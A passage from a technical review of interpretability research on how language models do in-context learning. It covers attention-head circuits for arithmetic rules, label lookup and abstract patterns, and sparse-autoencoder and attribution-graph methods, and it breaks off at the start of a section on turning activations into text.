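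Hu and colleagues started from function vectors but selected the heads differently. Todd and colleagues had ranked heads by their individual effects, whereas Hu and colleagues gave every head a coefficient and optimised all the coefficients together, favouring solutions with few heads. Inserting the outputs of the 33 selected heads into prompts without demonstrations gave 85% accuracy. The top 33 heads under Todd and colleagues' ranking gave only 31%, although 13 heads were on both lists. A head's individual effect therefore seems to be a poor predictor of what it contributes in combination with other heads.

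Next they replaced the outputs of some of the 33 heads with averages over all the rules, which removes the information about $k$. Keeping only the heads in layers 13 and 15 intact still gave 83%, while removing the information from only those two layers gave 5%. Three heads were enough for 79%.

Each head's output is a vector of 128 numbers, but six directions accounted for 97% of the variation in its average output across the 30 rules. Keeping only these directions gave 76% accuracy. After a change of coordinates, the position along each direction followed a wave as $k$ increased, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50.

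Waves of different periods can encode a number much as the hands of a clock encode the time. Take two of them, with the phases set to zero for simplicity:

| $k$ | $\cos(2\pi k/10)$ | $\cos(2\pi k/50)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.31 | 0.93 |
| 13 | −0.31 | −0.06 |
| 23 | −0.31 | −0.97 |

The faster wave has the same value for all three numbers because they share a units digit, and the slower wave separates them by size. To test whether the model uses this code, Hu and colleagues kept or removed groups of directions. When they kept only the directions with periods of 2, 5 and 10, the model usually got the units digit right even when the whole answer was wrong. When they removed those directions, the model often got the units digit wrong, and those errors accounted for nearly all of its wrong answers. The directions with periods of 25 and 50 carried the approximate size of $k$.

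Removing the period-2 direction alone made little difference. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because whether a number is odd or even is easy to guess. The two waves with period 10 may also make that direction redundant, since a number's units digit determines whether it is odd or even.

### What the heads take from each demonstration

A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so Hu and colleagues could trace the six directions back to the tokens that supplied them. For a head $h$, position $t$ contributes

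$$\alpha_t\, W_h O_h V_h\, z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the residual stream there, $\alpha_t$ is the attention it receives, $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $W_h$ keeps only the six directions. The contribution was largest at the output token of each demonstration, and it matched the code for $y_i - x_i$. From 5→8, the head took "3". It did so even in a prompt whose demonstrations followed different rules, so each demonstration supplies its own estimate of $k$.

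The estimates aren't independent. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly the residual stream at each output token pointed towards the right $k$, and correlated these strengths between demonstrations over 100 prompts per rule. In the two stronger heads, almost all the correlations were negative, so when one demonstration gave a weak signal, the others tended to give stronger ones. Since information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, Hu and colleagues suggest that later demonstrations correct errors from earlier ones.

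A short calculation shows how much this could steady the total. If each of the five signals $s_i$ has a variance of 1, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between two of them, then

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{5} s_i\Big) = 5 + 2\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}.$$

If the signals were independent, the variance of their total would be 5. The average correlations Hu and colleagues report imply about 1.5 for the first head, 1.2 for the second and 4.0 for the third. In the first two heads, the total therefore varies far less than it would if each demonstration contributed independently. The signals in this test exclude the attention weights, so the result isn't just a side effect of those weights summing to one.

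The evidence for self-correction is correlational so far. A direct test would be to weaken the signal from the first demonstration and check whether the signals from later demonstrations get stronger.

The account also fits some models better than others. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 91% correctly from demonstrations, but inserting even its best 210 heads gave only 34% accuracy, and inserting three gave 29%. Only one of those three heads used waves, and it was also the only one that clearly showed the negative correlations. Hu and colleagues suspect that the waves are missing because Qwen splits numbers into digits, while Llama 3 has a single token for every number below 100.

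Even in Llama models, high accuracy after an insertion doesn't show how much a head contributes in a normal run. When Hu and colleagues multiplied one head's output by five and inserted it in Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy reached 95%, compared with only 64% when the model worked from demonstrations. The head carries the information about $k$, but the model evidently uses it less effectively in a normal run.

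The heads for "add k" in Llama 3 8B are in layers 13 and 15, while the function induction heads for off-by-one sums are in layers 23 and 26. An exact match was unlikely because the studies used different versions of the model and different search methods. It also makes sense that the off-by-one heads are in later layers, because the model has to compute the sum before it can apply the rule. In Llama 2 7B, Ye and colleagues found no overlap between their function induction heads and the top ten function-vector heads from Todd and colleagues. "Add one" therefore doesn't seem to have a single location in these models.

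### Gaps in the arithmetic circuits

Neither study explains how a model computes the difference between two numbers. In "add k", the heads in layers 13 and 15 read $y_i - x_i$ from the output token, so some earlier component must already have related the output to the input. In the off-by-one sums, Ye and colleagues think the previous-token heads do this. Ablating these heads almost completely restored ordinary addition, so the off-by-one answers depend on them. But when Ye and colleagues inserted the heads' outputs into a copying prompt, those outputs promoted $x-1$ as well as $x+1$. They attribute this to the change of task and the averaging of outputs. That may be right, but the result leaves open whether the heads represent the direction of the error or only that there is an error.

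The listed circuit also doesn't explain how one of its six function induction heads gets information about the demonstrations. That head is in layer 25, but the earliest of the eight previous-token heads is in layer 29, and information can't flow back to an earlier layer. The layer-25 head must therefore get this information from components outside the listed circuit.

MLPs are an obvious place to look. When Ye and colleagues patched whole layers instead of single heads, they found that MLPs play critical roles at some positions, but left those roles for future work. MLPs probably help to apply the rule as well. As with function vectors, later components have to combine "+1" with the query's sum. Only three MLPs and two attention layers come after the heads in layer 39.

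Studies of ordinary arithmetic show that MLPs can do this kind of computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues traced the addition of two numbers to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of that MLP. Groups of these neurons compute the sum for waves of different periods, including 2, 5 and 10, as in the code for $k$. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that in models good at arithmetic, attention passes information along and MLPs combine it, while weaker models lack this division.

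MLPs may also matter at the demonstrations. In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) studied problems that Pythia-12B solved only after seeing one worked example, such as 1+3+4=8. The first MLP had a large effect at the example's result, and the information later moved to the final equals sign. When they gave the example a wrong result, accuracy on these problems fell from 100% to 37.4%. However, the model had no new rule to induce, so the study doesn't show how an MLP would turn a wrong result into the rule "+1".

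Ye and colleagues say that, despite their best efforts, the circuit doesn't fully meet two standard criteria. One is faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on its own, and the other is completeness, which checks that removing parts of it has the same effect as removing them from the full model. On faithfulness, the 18 heads recovered 78.4% of the shift in the logit difference:

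$$\frac{7.17 - 0.56}{7.17 - (-1.26)} = 0.784.$$

By this measure, the circuit alone brings the model most of the way to the new rule, but its logit difference of 0.56 is still positive, so on average it favours 6 over 7. Adding six more heads raised the share of the full effect recovered to 89%. Two of the six don't fit any of the three groups. One seems to weaken the ordinary answer, and the other attends to the equals signs of earlier demonstrations.

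Neither account covers conditional rules. Ye and colleagues limit their conclusions to two-step tasks whose second step is a shift, and "add k" is a shift with no condition. Only the base-8 prompts required the model to decide when to apply a shift, and Gemma-2 9B mostly failed on them, so there was no successful computation to trace.

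## Circuits traced for arbitrary labels and abstract patterns

With invented labels such as *foo* and *bar*, the answer is always in the prompt, unlike in an off-by-one sum, where it may not appear in the demonstrations. The model only has to work out which label goes with the query. Gao and Gao traced how three base models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) do this matching, from the demonstrations to the final logits. Their circuit is the most complete of those described here.

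Their prompts mostly have two classes and up to twelve demonstrations. Their measure of the model's preference is the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. Margins are in nats (natural-logarithm units), so a margin of 2 nats means that the correct label is $e^2$, or about 7, times as probable as the other.

### One prompt, layer by layer

In the prompt from the first section, *bar* labels complaints, *foo* labels pleasant sentences, and the query is a new complaint. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, numbered from 0, and the main steps are these:

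1. In layers 10 to 23, about twenty "writer" heads attend from each label token back to the sentence before it. They add the sentence's class to the residual stream at the label, so the stream at the first *bar* now contains both "bar" and "complaint".
2. In layers 22 and 23, two heads write the class of the query, also "complaint", at the final arrow.
3. From about layer 21 to layer 29, "reader" heads at the arrow compare the query's class with the classes stored at the labels. They attend to the labels that match and copy them. There are about ninety readers in all.
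4. In the last six layers, other heads and MLPs use what the readers have collected to raise the logit of *bar*.

Gao and Gao call the residual stream at a label token a slot and compare it to a dictionary entry. The class is the key that a reader head uses to find the slot, and the label is the value it copies. A reader head finds *bar* because the sentence before it was a complaint, whereas an ordinary induction head relies on the preceding token, as when it finds *seven* after *red*.

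### Separating the key from the value

To show that the class and the label work in these two ways, Gao and Gao used pairs of prompts that differed in only one way. In one kind of pair, they swapped *foo* and *bar* throughout, which lowered Qwen's margin for the original answer by 7.18 nats. In another, they replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence from the other class but kept its label, so that *foo* might now follow a complaint. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats.

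They then took the key vectors or the value vectors at the label tokens from the changed prompt and inserted them into the original one. For the eight readers with the most sharply focused attention, the margin changed as follows:

| Change to the prompt | Keys inserted | Values inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced with one of the other class | −0.55 | +0.10 |

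Swapping the labels affects the answer through the values, and changing a sentence's class affects it through the keys. These eight heads account for only part of each effect, but the values of all the heads in layers 21 to 29 account for 86% of the label swap's effect. Replacing a complaint with a different complaint of the same length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so a sentence's class seems to be the only information from its slot that affects the answer.

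Gao and Gao reproduced the label swap exactly when they inserted both keys and values at the label tokens in every layer. This would happen in any transformer, even one with random weights, because the two prompts differ only at the label tokens and the patch replaces everything that other positions can read from those tokens. The patch is informative only when it is limited to certain layers, or to keys or values alone.

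*Task Schema and Binding* (2025) distinguishes the kind of answer from the particular pairing, whereas Gao and Gao's distinction lies within a single label token. The paper patches late MLPs to change the kind of answer, for example from a sport to a food, and patches the whole residual stream to change a pairing, such as whether Tim goes with tennis or basketball.

### Repeated labels and recent labels

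Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. The increase in accuracy from one to two demonstrations depends on labels repeating in the prompt. The model can retrieve a label that appears only once, as long as other labels repeat.

Gao and Gao explain this with a gate on the readers' attention. Attention weights must sum to one, so readers with nothing to copy must still attend somewhere, and they attend to the first token of the prompt. In layers 1 to 9, sixteen heads detect label tokens that have occurred before. Later heads collect this information at the arrow as a single direction in the residual stream. That direction lowers the first token's attention score, which shifts the readers' attention to the slots.

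When four demonstrations had four different labels, one reader put 91% of its attention on the first token. Adding the gate direction cut this to 37% and raised the margin by 0.58 nats. But the gate is less well understood than the slots. Removing the sixteen heads eliminated only about half the difference in gate signal between prompts with and without repeated labels, and Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from. They could trace only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer through the twenty readers they tested. The gate is also much weaker in Llama, which answered with a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.

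They have better evidence about why a gate forms. They trained transformers with only 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. When looking up the label always gave the right answer, the models learned the task without a gate. In another version, prompts without repeated labels had unpredictable answers, so looking up the label didn't help on those prompts. Four of five models learned this version, and all four developed a gate. Pretraining may create a similar pressure, because most text isn't a list of labelled examples and copying from it would usually be a mistake.

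The readers also favour recent slots. About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, counter this by suppressing the most recent label. Removing these heads nearly tripled the average margin but left the model biased towards the last label. Weak brakes could produce the kind of recency bias that Zhao and colleagues corrected for in GPT-3.

### How much of the answer passes through the readers

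To measure how much the readers contribute, Gao and Gao changed the class of one demonstration's sentence, then inserted only the outputs of twenty readers from the changed prompt into the original. With rare invented words as labels, this moved Qwen's margin by 1.08 nats, or 60% of the 1.80-nat shift from the full change. With *foo* and *bar* as labels, the share was 57%. The twenty readers accounted for the whole effect in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama. The full population of readers may account for more.

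No reader matters much individually. Removing the most important one in Qwen lowered the margin by 0.09 nats, while removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Gao and Gao think the model uses so many heads because each one's output is limited in this way. That can't be the whole reason, because amplifying a few readers didn't fully make up for losing the rest. When Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty, the margin fell by 0.89 nats with rare labels. Multiplying the outputs of the other three by four still left it 0.46 nats too low, so the missing heads must have supplied something that the three lacked.

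They also kept only the heads they had identified and replaced the output of each remaining head at the query with an average or with its output from another prompt. With 79 heads, Qwen kept about 60% of its margin. With 189 of its 1,152 heads, the margin on symbol-like labels rose from 0.55 nats to about 1.4, because many of the late heads they had left out reduce it. The 189 heads are enough to pick the label, but they don't reproduce the full model, which is much less confident. The test left the label positions untouched, so it covers only how the model reads information from those positions, not how it writes information there.

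### Predictions that failed

Gao and Gao made several numerical predictions, and some were wrong. One concerned the share $m$ of a reader's attention that goes to matching slots. If $n$ of the $N$ slots match the query's class, the softmax gives

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + c},$$

where $L$ is the attention score of a matching slot relative to a non-matching one, and $c$ covers the first token and the rest of the prompt. This is the formula from the first section that failed on longer prompts. With eighteen demonstrations, the median error was 0.15 in Qwen, when Gao and Gao had set 0.07 as the limit for success. One head put 18% of its attention on six matching slots and 19% on nine. They can't yet explain why a head's total stays so nearly fixed.

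They also expected that removing the seven heads that contribute most directly to the logits would lower a margin of 0.68 by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The margin fell by 0.16, and the confidence interval included zero. They predicted that fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations would strengthen the brakes, because a recency bias lowers accuracy more on those prompts. The brakes stayed about as strong as after fine-tuning on short prompts, and both kinds of fine-tuning made the model depend about three times as much on the readers.

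These failures are all consistent with the separation of keys and values, but they show that the account can't yet predict how the strength of each part changes with longer prompts or further training.

### An internal account of flipped labels

Large models follow flipped labels and small ones mostly don't. Gao and Gao looked for the internal cause in Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They labelled sentences about animals and food with the words *animal* and *food*, and did the same for three other pairs of classes. Then they swapped the two words. In both versions, the "correct" label was the one that the demonstrations supported. From the two margins they calculated

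$$R = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} + M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} - M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}.$$

$R$ is the part of the margin that depends on the demonstrations, and $P$ is the part that depends on the meaning of the label words. For the 4B model, margins of 5.40 and 0.35 give $R \approx 2.87$ and $P \approx 2.52$. In the earlier sum $S$, $P$ measures the habit $b$, and $R$ measures the total weight of the demonstrations.

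| Model size | $R$ | $P$ | Flipped-label margin | Word meaning held back by brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 1.73 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 | 2.06 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 | 3.61 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 | 4.03 |

The flipped-label margin equals $R-P$ by definition, so saying that $R$ grows faster than $P$ only restates the behaviour. The internal evidence concerns which components produce $R$ and $P$. The readers account for most of $R$, although they need additional heads when the labels are real words. $P$ comes largely from outside the lookup circuit. In Qwen3-4B, removing the MLPs outside a few late layers caused a drop of 3.8 nats with natural labels but only 1.1 with symbols.

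The 0.6B model already had readers, brakes and a working gate, so larger models in this family don't need a new component to follow flipped labels. Factors other than size also matter, since OLMo-2 1B, a larger model from another family, showed no matching by class at any of the six points in its training that Gao and Gao examined.

Gao and Gao emphasise that the brakes suppress more word meaning as the flipped-label margin rises. But larger models also have more word meaning to suppress. Adding the last column to $P$ roughly estimates what word meaning would contribute without brakes. The brakes suppress between 57% and 61% of that estimate at every size, with no upward trend, while $R$ rises from 38% of it to 57% as the models get larger. The stronger pull of the demonstrations therefore seems to explain the rising margin better than the brakes do. This comparison is approximate, because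 Gao and Gao removed one head at a time, and the effects of separate heads may not be additive.

Training Qwen3-4B to follow instructions multiplied both $R$ and $P$ by about 2.5, so their ratio hardly changed. The heads identified in the base model still did most of the lookup.

### The three steps that Cho and colleagues had found

Gao and Gao's circuit builds on one that Cho, Kato and colleagues outlined in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2025). They studied Llama 3 and Falcon models with up to 70 billion parameters on ordinary sentence classification, with four demonstrations. They found that the model first encodes each text at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". The label token takes up this information. The last token of the query then attends to labels whose texts resemble the query and copies them.

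Cho and colleagues recommended that later work reduce these steps to a small set of heads and measure the connections between them. Gao and Gao did much of this, but their set of heads was not small. They also separated the slot's key from its value and added the gate and the brakes.

The earlier ablations suggest that the outline leaves out some routes. Llama 3 8B scored 68.6% with demonstrations and 50.7% without them. Blocking all attention from the end of the query to the labels lowered the score by only 10.2 points, so the demonstrations must also have helped in some other way. Blocking attention from the labels to the token before them lowered it by only 3.4 points. Gao and Gao's writers attend to the words of the sentence itself, which would bypass that block.

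The two studies also differ on why model size changes the effect of wrong labels. Cho and colleagues propose that the label's meaning and the text's meaning share some directions in the residual stream, so a wrong label weakens the text information stored with it. Larger models have more dimensions, which would reduce this overlap. They inferred this from how the information combines at the label and did not compare overlap across model sizes. In Gao and Gao's explanation, the demonstrations' labels compete with the words' meanings at the query. Both effects could be real, but only the second is supported by measurements at several model sizes.

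### Patterns of arbitrary tokens

To solve the ABA and ABB patterns from the section on small trained models, a model has to carry over a role, such as "same as the first word". Looking up a label isn't enough. After *iac ilege iac* and *ptest yi ptest*, the right continuation of *ks ixe* is *ks*, which doesn't occur in either demonstration. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3.1 70B does this. The model was right 95% of the time with two demonstrations.

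They describe three kinds of attention head, in this order through the layers:

1. Symbol abstraction heads act at the third word of each demonstration. They attend to the earlier word that matches it and output that word's role, A for the first word or B for the second.
2. Symbolic induction heads act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third words of the demonstrations and copy their role, here A.
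3. Retrieval heads, also at the end, attend to the word in the query that has this role and copy it, here *ks*.

To separate the role from the word, Yang and colleagues compared three prompts:

| Prompt | Demonstrations | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *iac ilege iac*, *ptest yi ptest* | *ks ixe* | *ks* |
| Different role | *ilege iac iac*, *yi ptest ptest* | *ixe ks* | *ks* |
| Different word | *iac ilege iac*, *ptest yi ptest* | *ixe ks* | *ixe* |

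Suppose an activation from the "different role" prompt replaces the corresponding one in the original. If it stands for the answer word, nothing should change, because both answers are *ks*. If it stands for the role, the model should now choose the second word of *ks ixe* and answer *ixe*. With the "different word" prompt, the predictions reverse. The role is the same as in the original, so only an activation that stands for the word should change the answer to *ixe*. Yang and colleagues scored each replacement by how far it moved the logits towards *ixe*:

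$$s = \big(f(c^*)[\textit{ixe}] - f(c^*)[\textit{ks}]\big) - \big(f(c)[\textit{ixe}] - f(c)[\textit{ks}]\big),$$

where $f(c)$ gives the logits for the original prompt and $f(c^*)$ those after the replacement.

Role effects appeared in early layers at the third words of the demonstrations, then in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Word effects appeared in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. The proposed circuit requires this order. When Yang and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to almost zero. In the control conditions, they had to ablate nearly all of the model's heads to get the same result.

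The outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contain some information about the particular words, so the roles are not perfectly abstract. But Yang and colleagues trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB with one set of words, and it was over 98% accurate on a completely different set. The outputs therefore also represent the role in a way that doesn't depend on the words. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model carries out symbolic processing exactly or only approximates it.

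The same three stages appeared in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and smaller Llama models. GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust evidence of abstraction heads. Llama-3.1 70B also used three stages for analogies between strings of letters and between words. But for word analogies, a head's importance for one relation poorly predicted its importance for others, so different relations share an order of operations more than a fixed set of heads. The small transformers that Li and Webb trained found a different solution even for ABA and ABB.

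### What a function vector does in this circuit

Yang and colleagues found that a head's score as a symbolic induction head correlated at 0.86 with its function-vector score, but at only 0.11 with its score as an ordinary induction head. The 0.86 correlation is less surprising than it looks, because both measures depend on how a head's output at the end of the prompt affects the answer, and the researchers calculated both measures on ABA and ABB prompts.

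Wessel tested the connection more directly in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*. Inserting function vectors into prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy to as much as 86%. The vectors could largely replace the symbolic induction stage, but they depended on an intact retrieval stage. At least for this task, the function vector supplies the role, and retrieval heads in later layers find the word that has it.

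Wessel also inserted activations from prompts with more demonstrations into prompts with only one, which raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. The later parts of the circuit must therefore have been able to work in the shorter prompts but lacked a strong enough signal.

### Lookup or operations on symbols

Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in their setting is retrieval, and report no step that resembles fitting a rule. Yang and colleagues conclude that language models can reason over abstract variables. Part of this difference is a matter of description. Every attention head matches queries with keys and copies values, so someone could describe either circuit as a series of lookups:

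| Heads | What they match | What they copy |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Class of the sentence | Label |
| Symbol abstraction heads | Identity of the word | Its position in the example |
| Symbolic induction heads | Position in the example | Role |
| Retrieval heads | Role | Word |

Symbolic induction heads seem mainly to attend to the corresponding position in each demonstration and copy the role there. Their name suggests instead that they predict the next role from the previous one, much as an ordinary induction head predicts the next token. Yang and colleagues tested this with four-word patterns such as AABA and ABCB. Similarities between the heads' query vectors correlated at 0.63 with position in the example and 0.33 with the previous role. For the key vectors, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.29. Like Gao and Gao's lookup, this process doesn't involve comparing candidate rules or fitting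 one to the data.

Conversely, the key in Gao and Gao's slots is fairly abstract. It is the same whatever the complaint is about, and Yang and colleagues require that kind of independence from content in a variable.

Whatever words are used, the pattern task still requires a step that sentence labelling does not. In sentence labelling, the model copies the answer, *bar*, from a demonstration. In the pattern task, it copies a role from the demonstrations and must then find the word in the query that fills that role. This extra step lets it answer with a word that no demonstration contains. The function induction heads in the faulty sums also retrieve something that the model must still apply to the query. Gao and Gao's task never requires such a step, so its absence from their circuit is little evidence of whether language models can do it.

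In Gao and Gao's prompts, the model never learned to use some classes, however many demonstrations it was given. These included whether a property of a word was odd or even, what its third letter was, and rules about digits. The model did not represent any of these classes linearly at the final arrow. When Gao and Gao wrote the class into the slots and the query by hand, accuracy on the odd-or-even prompts rose from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the circuit could at least partly use a class that the model had failed to compute. Demonstrations seem able to attach a new label to a class the model already represents, but not to make it represent a new class. The evidence for that limit is correlational and comes from a few classes in small models answering in a single pass.

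The model determines roles A and B by comparing words within each demonstration, since *ks* has neither role outside the prompt. This makes the pattern circuit more flexible than the labelling circuit, but attention heads can easily detect that two tokens are identical, and ordinary induction heads already do this. Neither study shows a model building an unfamiliar operation from its demonstrations.

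Combining the two tasks in one experiment could show how much their circuits overlap. The prompts would label whole patterns, with *iac ilege iac* followed by *foo* and *ptest yi yi* followed by *bar*, and the same model would also complete unlabelled patterns. If the circuits share their early parts, ablating the symbol abstraction heads should impair both tasks, while ablating the retrieval heads should impair only the completions. If the model failed to learn the labels, as it did with odd and even, that would mean it can use a role to complete a pattern but not to look up a label.

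## Reading features and text from activations

The circuit studies depended on well-chosen comparisons, such as between faulty and ordinary sums, and choosing them required knowing the task. Researchers have also built tools that describe an activation without a separate hypothesis for each task. Some split the activation into parts from a learned dictionary, and others translate it into sentences.

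### Sparse autoencoders

An activation mixes many pieces of information, and a single number in the vector rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from many thousands:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $f$ contains one strength per feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. In the usual version, training minimises

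$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |f_k|.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. Take the activation (2, 1) and three directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and a third that points along (2, 1). The first two together rebuild the activation with strengths 2 and 1, for a sparsity penalty of $3\lambda$. The third alone rebuilds it with strength $\sqrt5$, for a penalty of about $2.24\lambda$, so training favours the third direction. Researchers then usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

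### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma-1 2B, a small Google model with 18 layers. They studied 23 tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and translation, most of them from Todd and colleagues' work on function vectors.

Their first attempt was to pass task vectors through the autoencoder. This gave more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector worked less well than the original. Part of the trouble is that a task vector averages many activations, while the autoencoder had learned from single ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore kept the feature directions but adjusted their strengths $\theta$ to minimise

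$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1,$$

where the first term is low when the rebuilt vector makes the right answers likely on prompts without demonstrations. Across several models, this removed 50% to 80% of the features and preserved the vector's effect.

Many of the remaining features had a clear connection to the task. In ordinary text such as "hot and cold", an antonym feature activates on "and", just before the second word of the pair. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. They also found task-detection features, which activate after the text has completed an example of the task. In few-shot prompts, the two kinds are active at different places:

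| Token in the prompt | Share of execution features' activation | Share of detection features' activation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Arrow | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Output | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Line break | 0.5% | 0.01% |

Adding one execution feature to a prompt without demonstrations usually helped with only one task. The main exceptions were related tasks, such as several translation tasks that shared a general translation feature, so something else must determine the language. Ablating a task's strongest detection feature usually weakened the matching execution feature substantially. This effect was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for putting verbs into the *-ing* form.

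Kharlapenko and colleagues measured the faithfulness of a set of features, or how much of the behaviour they recover, by setting all other features to zero. The full model scores 1, and the model with none of the features scores 0. Circuits of 500 nodes, each a feature at one type of token, averaged 0.6 across tasks. Between 10 and 60 nodes were enough when the researchers restricted the ablation to layers 11 and 12. But disabling a task took several hundred nodes, which suggests considerable redundancy.

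This makes the contents of function vectors interpretable, but the circuit starts rather late in the computation. The search covered only layers 10 to 17, partly because the method's estimates were poor in earlier layers. An antonym feature that activates on *cold* depends on some earlier comparison of *cold* with *hot*, which the circuit doesn't include. The arithmetic circuits had a similar gap.

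The method also needs the right answers to adjust $\theta$, although the autoencoder learns its features without information about the task. Those features are learned from ordinary web text, so an antonym feature is unsurprising. A mapping that exists only in one prompt may have no feature of its own. It would then appear as a combination of existing features or be missing from the reconstruction.

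### Similar descriptions, different effects

A feature with a clear description may not affect the answer. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that activate on a question about the colour of grass. The texts that activate them look alike, and both features raise the logits of words for green. Inhibiting the first changes the answer from *green* to *red*, but inhibiting the second does not change it. The second feature instead affects answers about numerical colour codes, and inhibiting it on a question about the code for green makes the model output the code for blue.

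They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change a particular answer. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random rankings average 0.5. When the model saw only the texts that activated each feature most strongly, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding information about which later features each one connects to improved the score to 0.381, and adding the output words improved it to 0.355.

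Kharlapenko and colleagues tested their features by intervention, so their main results don't depend on such descriptions. The problem is more serious for anyone who infers the rule in a new few-shot prompt only from the descriptions of its active features.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue for going back to individual neurons as an alternative to learned features, judging each neuron by what it adds to the output as well as by what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They tested the approach on facts rather than rules from a prompt, but Feucht and colleagues' 28 addition neurons suggest that it could work for arithmetic too.

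### Attribution graphs and the choice of demonstrations

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, connect features into a diagram of a single model run. Each arrow shows how much one feature adds to a later feature or to a logit. Transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders, replace the MLPs by predicting each MLP's output from its input. The original method keeps the attention weights fixed at their values from the real run.

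Fixing the weights makes the arrows easy to calculate. Suppose a feature with direction $d$ and strength $f$ is active at position $j$, and a head at position $i$ gives that position the attention weight $a_{ij}$. Apart from normalisation, the feature's contribution through the head is

$$a_{ij}\, f\, d\, W_V W_O,$$

where $W_V$ turns the residual stream into value vectors. For the past-tense prompts, such a graph could show that information from *make*→*made* reached the answer with a weight of 0.6, and that information from *let*→*let* arrived with 0.1. It would treat both numbers as given. But the model's preference for *make*→*made* is an important part of how it resolves the ambiguity, and the graph can't explain it.

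Kharlapenko and colleagues also held attention patterns fixed in the experiment that linked detection features to execution features. The experiment shows that information about the task moves from the outputs to the arrows, but it can't show whether detection features also help determine which outputs the heads attend to.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence that this choice matters. They measured how evenly the function-vector heads spread their attention over $n$ demonstrations with

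$$\hat H = \frac{-\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i}{\log n},$$

where $p_i$ is the share that demonstration $i$ receives. Even attention gives 1, and attention to a single demonstration gives 0. When every demonstration was unambiguous, $\hat H$ stayed above 0.95 whether or not information could flow between demonstrations. When some were ambiguous, letting information flow lowered $\hat H$ by 0.08 to 0.15 on average. For three demonstrations, a change from equal shares to 60%, 20% and 20% lowers it by about 0.13.

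Features could help explain such a shift. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah returns to Elhage and colleagues' framework for attention heads and restates it in terms of features. If the residual stream at the final token is a sum of features $f_m d_m$, and the stream at a demonstration is a sum $g_n d_n$, the attention score before scaling splits into pairs:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_m \sum_n f_m\, g_n\, (d_m W_Q)\cdot(d_n W_K).$$

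This leaves out biases, normalisation and reconstruction error. A large term might pair a feature for "a verb form comes next" with one for "this output differs from its input". That pairing would provide a proper hypothesis about why *make*→*made* attracts attention.

One limit of the split is that 50 active features at each position produce 2,500 pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Another is that the softmax makes each demonstration's share of attention depend on the other demonstrations' scores. If two demonstrations have scores of 1, each gets half of their combined attention. If the second score falls to 0, the first demonstration's share rises to 73%, although its own score has not changed. A complete account would therefore also have to explain the scores of demonstrations that receive little attention. Wang and colleagues' interventions on whole query and key vectors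 do not identify the features responsible.

### Turning an activation into text

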